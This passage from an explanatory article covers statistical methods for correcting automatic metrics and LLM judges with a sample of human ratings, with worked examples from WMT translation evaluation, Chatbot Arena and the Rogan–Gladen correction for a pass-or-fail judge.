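The term λ*m*_U is the metric's result for the unjudged segments, scaled by the weight. The part in brackets is the correction, the difference between people's scores and the scaled metric on segments that have both. In the example, the estimate is 0.5 × 3.0 + (2.0 − 0.5 × 5.0) = 1.0.

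This is only half the lead that the raters found. Rearranging the formula as *h*_L + λ(*m*_U − *m*_L) shows why. The metric favoured A by 5.0 points on the judged segments but by only 3.0 on the rest, so the raters were probably given segments that happened to suit A. The estimate therefore starts from the raters' 2.0-point lead and subtracts half of the two-point gap in the metric's results.

The weight λ also allows for different scales, so people can score from 0 to 100 while the metric ranges from 0 to 1. If λ is 0, the estimate is the human average.

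The estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many random samples would be the true human difference, δ. Because the judged segments are a random sample, the metric difference has the same expected value, μ, in both parts. The expected estimate is therefore λμ + (δ − λμ), which equals δ. Any bias in the metric is part of μ, which cancels out. If a fault added 10 points to every score the metric gave A, the estimate would still be 0.5 × 13.0 + (2.0 − 0.5 × 15.0) = 1.0.

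Gao and colleagues checked this on WMT data by treating all the human scores in a dataset as the truth and repeatedly hiding most of them. They calculated 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true difference 95% of the time. Intervals based only on the LLM judge GEMBA were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The combined intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those based only on the human scores that weren't hidden.

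### How many judgments it saves

The benefit of adding the metric is a more precise estimate. Let L be the number of judged segments and U the number of unjudged ones. Let *V*_h and *V*_m be the variances of the human and metric differences from segment to segment, and *C* their covariance, which is large when the metric and the raters favour A on the same segments. With human scores alone, the variance of the estimate is *V*_h/L. Adding the metric changes it to:

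*V*_h/L − 2λ*C*/L + λ²*V*_m(1/L + 1/U)

The term with *C* lowers the variance, and the last term is noise that the metric adds. The variance is smallest when:

λ = *C* / (*V*_m(1 + L/U))

Putting this weight back into the formula shows that the variance falls by the following share, where *r* is the correlation between the human and metric differences:

Share saved = *r*² × U/(L + U)

The number of human judgments needed falls by the same share, because the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of judgments. With L = 200, U = 1,800 and *r* = 0.5, the reduction is 0.25 × 0.9, or 22.5%, so the 200 judged segments give as precise an estimate as 258 would without the metric.

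In the example, 0.5 would be the best weight if the standard deviation were 20 points for the human differences and 18 for the metric differences. A's estimated lead would then be 2.0 points, plus or minus 2.8, from the human scores alone, and 1.0, plus or minus 2.4, from the human and metric scores combined, so neither result would show that A is better.

Scoring more outputs automatically helps only up to a point. With *r* at 0.5, 200 unjudged segments would save 12.5%, and even an unlimited number would save no more than 25%. To save much more, developers need a higher correlation:

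| Correlation of the differences | Largest possible saving | What 200 judged segments are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 220 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 267 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 392 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 1,053 |

A negative correlation between the metric and human scores saves as many human judgments as a positive one of the same size, because the formula squares the correlation. When the correlation is negative, the best weight is also negative, so the estimate treats higher metric scores as a sign of lower human scores.

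### Savings in practice

Chaganty and colleagues collected 10,000 judgments from crowdworkers, who rated news summaries and checked answers to questions. Adding automatic metrics such as ROUGE reduced the number of judgments needed by only 7–13%. The researchers also proved that no other unbiased method using the same metric could guarantee a lower variance, so a better formula would not have helped much.

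The metrics were partly to blame. Of 1,455 distinct answers, 815 were correct but scored below 0.5 on ROUGE. Inconsistent raters also limited the saving. Let γ be the variance caused by differences between raters, divided by the variance in the outputs' true quality. If ρ is the metric's correlation with true quality, the largest possible saving is:

ρ² / (1 + γ)

For the overall quality of summaries, γ was 1.0, so even a perfect metric would only have halved the number of human judgments needed. A metric can correlate perfectly with quality and still score everything ten points too high, and developers need human raters to detect this.

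Asking crowdworkers to correct the summaries, and measuring how much they changed them, reduced γ to 0.36 and raised the limit to 74%. But each corrected summary cost about $0.40, compared with $0.15 for a rating, so the total cost might not have been lower. The amount of editing a summary needs is also not quite the same as its quality.

LLM judges have done somewhat better. In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) took about 16,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 20 models and treated only a few of them as available. They had GPT-4o mini choose the better answer in every comparison, then estimated the models' Bradley–Terry ratings from its choices and the few human votes. The combined ratings were as precise as ratings from 20–25% more human votes alone. Across all the judges they tried, the range was 20–35%, which means that adding a judge reduced the human votes needed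 for the same precision by 17–26%.

Gao and colleagues turned the saving into a way of ranking metrics. For each pair of systems, they calculate the correlation between the human and metric differences and square it. The average over all pairs is the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio, or PPSR. They calculated it for 25 to 35 metrics on each of six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024. These are the best metrics on five of them, with the correlation between each metric's system averages and people's:

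| Dataset | Metric with the largest saving | Correlation of system averages | Judgments saved (PPSR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX-XL | 0.94 | 15.5% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX-XXL | 0.95 | 13.5% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 0.94 | 9.3% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 0.99 | 18.6% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 0.99 | 10.1% |

None of these metrics would save as much as a fifth of the human work, although they are excellent by the usual standards. On the Chinese–English dataset, BLEU would have saved 0.5%, and the metric with the highest correlation for system averages (0.98) would have saved 6.4%.

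The two columns differ because many of the metric's errors cancel out in a system's average, whereas the saving depends on how well the metric predicts the difference between two systems' scores on a single segment. Differences are harder to predict than single scores. Recognising that a sentence is difficult helps a metric predict a single score, but not a difference, because the difficulty affects both systems. For Chinese–English, the average correlation across metrics and pairs of systems was 0.34 for single scores and 0.17 for differences.

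A 9.3% saving can still be worthwhile. In a comparison that needed 1,000 segments, raters would have 93 fewer segments to judge, or 186 fewer translations. The professional linguists who re-evaluated the WMT24 translations took about six minutes on each, so this would save almost 20 hours of work. The LLM judges that led at WMT26 would probably save more, since they agree with people more closely on single segments.

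How researchers choose segments can matter much more than which metric they use. Raters should judge both systems on the same segments. For Chinese–English, Gao and colleagues estimate that using different segments for each system would have raised the variance of the human-only comparison by 128%, so researchers would have needed more than twice as many judgments to compensate. The increase was much smaller in the 2023 datasets, at 16–18%.

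The combined method also needs a reasonable number of judged segments, because developers use them to estimate the best weight. In simulations with two equally good systems and only 20 judged segments, the standard test found a false difference up to 12.3% of the time instead of 5%. A permutation test kept the rate close to 5%, so it is the safer choice for small samples.

### When the judge is no better than the model

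Developers most want to save human work when evaluating their newest models, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on these savings for yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether an answer is correct. If the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human judgments needed by more than half, however many outputs the judge scores. The proof assumes that the judge is right at least half the time and that people check a random sample.

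An example shows why. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. Here are three possible judges, each of which makes 100 mistakes and so agrees with the experts on 90% of the answers:

| Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Pass rate according to the judge | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 80% | 44% |
| 50 | 50 | 90% | 20% |
| 10 | 90 | 98% | 4% |

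A strong model makes few errors, so even an accurate judge may make as many mistakes as the model does. The judge in the top row catches every wrong answer, but half of the answers it rejects are correct. The judge in the bottom row catches only ten of the 100 wrong answers, so its verdicts contain almost no information about the model's failures.

The table also shows that a judge's agreement rate is a poor guide to the error in its pass rate. All three judges agree with the experts equally often, but their uncorrected pass rates range from 80% to 98%, while the true rate is 90%. Dorner and colleagues calculate that, without further assumptions, a judge would need more than 99% agreement to rank models that differ by only a couple of percentage points.

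They also calculated the largest possible savings on real data. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the saving was below half for all six models, though close to half for some. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, it was often much lower. The exception was Llama 2 7B, which was far weaker than its judges. The saving rose slightly when judges gave a probability instead of a yes or no, but it stayed below half when the model was stronger than the judge.

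The limit is higher when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the largest possible saving rises from a half to three quarters. For example, checking a summary's dates against the article is easier than writing the summary, so an LLM judge might save a good deal of work, but judging whether a research proposal is promising may be as hard as writing one. The same limit applies when researchers use experts to correct the verdicts of crowdworkers, who are also a cheap and imperfect substitute.

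### Correcting a yes-or-no judge

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction that works for yes-or-no verdicts. They used it to estimate how common a disease is from a screening test that sometimes gives the wrong result. Estimating the true pass rate of answers from an LLM judge's pass-or-fail verdicts is the same problem.

Let *b* be the true share of acceptable answers, *p* the share of acceptable answers that the judge passes, and *q* the share of unacceptable answers that it fails. The judge passes some answers correctly and others by mistake, so its overall pass rate, *J*, is:

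*J* = *pb* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*)

Solving for *b* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

*b* = (*J* + *q* − 1) / (*p* + *q* − 1)

Suppose an LLM judge passes 80% of a pharmacy chatbot's answers. Pharmacists check a random sample of 200 answers and find that the judge passes 90% of the acceptable ones and fails 70% of the unacceptable ones. The corrected estimate of the share of acceptable answers is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1), or about 83%.

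That figure is uncertain because only about 33 of the 200 answers would be unacceptable, so *q* could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 86%. The corrected rate would then be anywhere from 77% to 87%, even if the other two numbers were exact. The closer *p* + *q* is to 1, the more the formula magnifies such errors. At exactly 1, the judge passes good and bad answers equally often, and the formula fails because it divides by zero.

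With this method, developers can measure *p* and *q* once and reuse them, whereas the prediction-powered estimate needs new human judgments for each comparison. But reusing them is risky when the chatbot changes. Suppose a new version's mistakes are more persuasive, so the judge fails only 50% of them. If 75% of its answers are acceptable, the judge will pass 0.90 × 0.75 + 0.50 × 0.25, or 80%. Developers who still assumed that *q* was 70% would again calculate that 83% were acceptable, and wouldn't notice that the chatbot had become worse.

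The judge's error rates can also vary between kinds of output. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes both error rates in its estimate, and one version of the estimate lets them differ between groups of outputs.

### Biased samples and mistaken raters

All these corrections assume the metric makes the same kinds of error on unjudged outputs as on judged ones. Choosing outputs for human judgment at random makes this true on average, but developers are often tempted to choose the most difficult or suspicious ones instead.

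Suppose that the 200 judged segments in the translation example were the hardest ones instead of a random sample. On hard segments, the metric gives A a lead of 5.0 when human raters give it 2.0. On the other 1,800, the metric is exactly right that A leads by 3.0. A's true lead over all 2,000 segments is 2.9, but the formula still gives 1.0 because it corrects the easy segments for an error that occurs only on hard ones. WMT25 raters judged the half of the test set on which the systems differed most, so their scores can't safely correct a metric's results for the other half.

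Developers can still give extra attention to risky questions. The pharmacy could divide its questions into groups, such as overdoses and opening hours, and have people judge a random sample from each. It would then correct the automatic scores for each group separately and weight the results by how often customers ask each kind of question. Boyeau and colleagues also offer versions of their method for cases where the judged outputs differ from the unjudged ones in known ways.

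If human raters are merely inconsistent, the estimate stays unbiased and the method just saves less human labeling, but when most raters make the same mistake, the correction adds that mistake to the estimate. Suppose 80% of the chatbot's answers are acceptable and the LLM judge rates every one correctly. Hurried human raters miss half of the unacceptable answers, so they pass 90% of all answers. The method treats the ten-point gap as the judge's bias and, with λ at 1, raises the accurate estimate of 80% to 90%.
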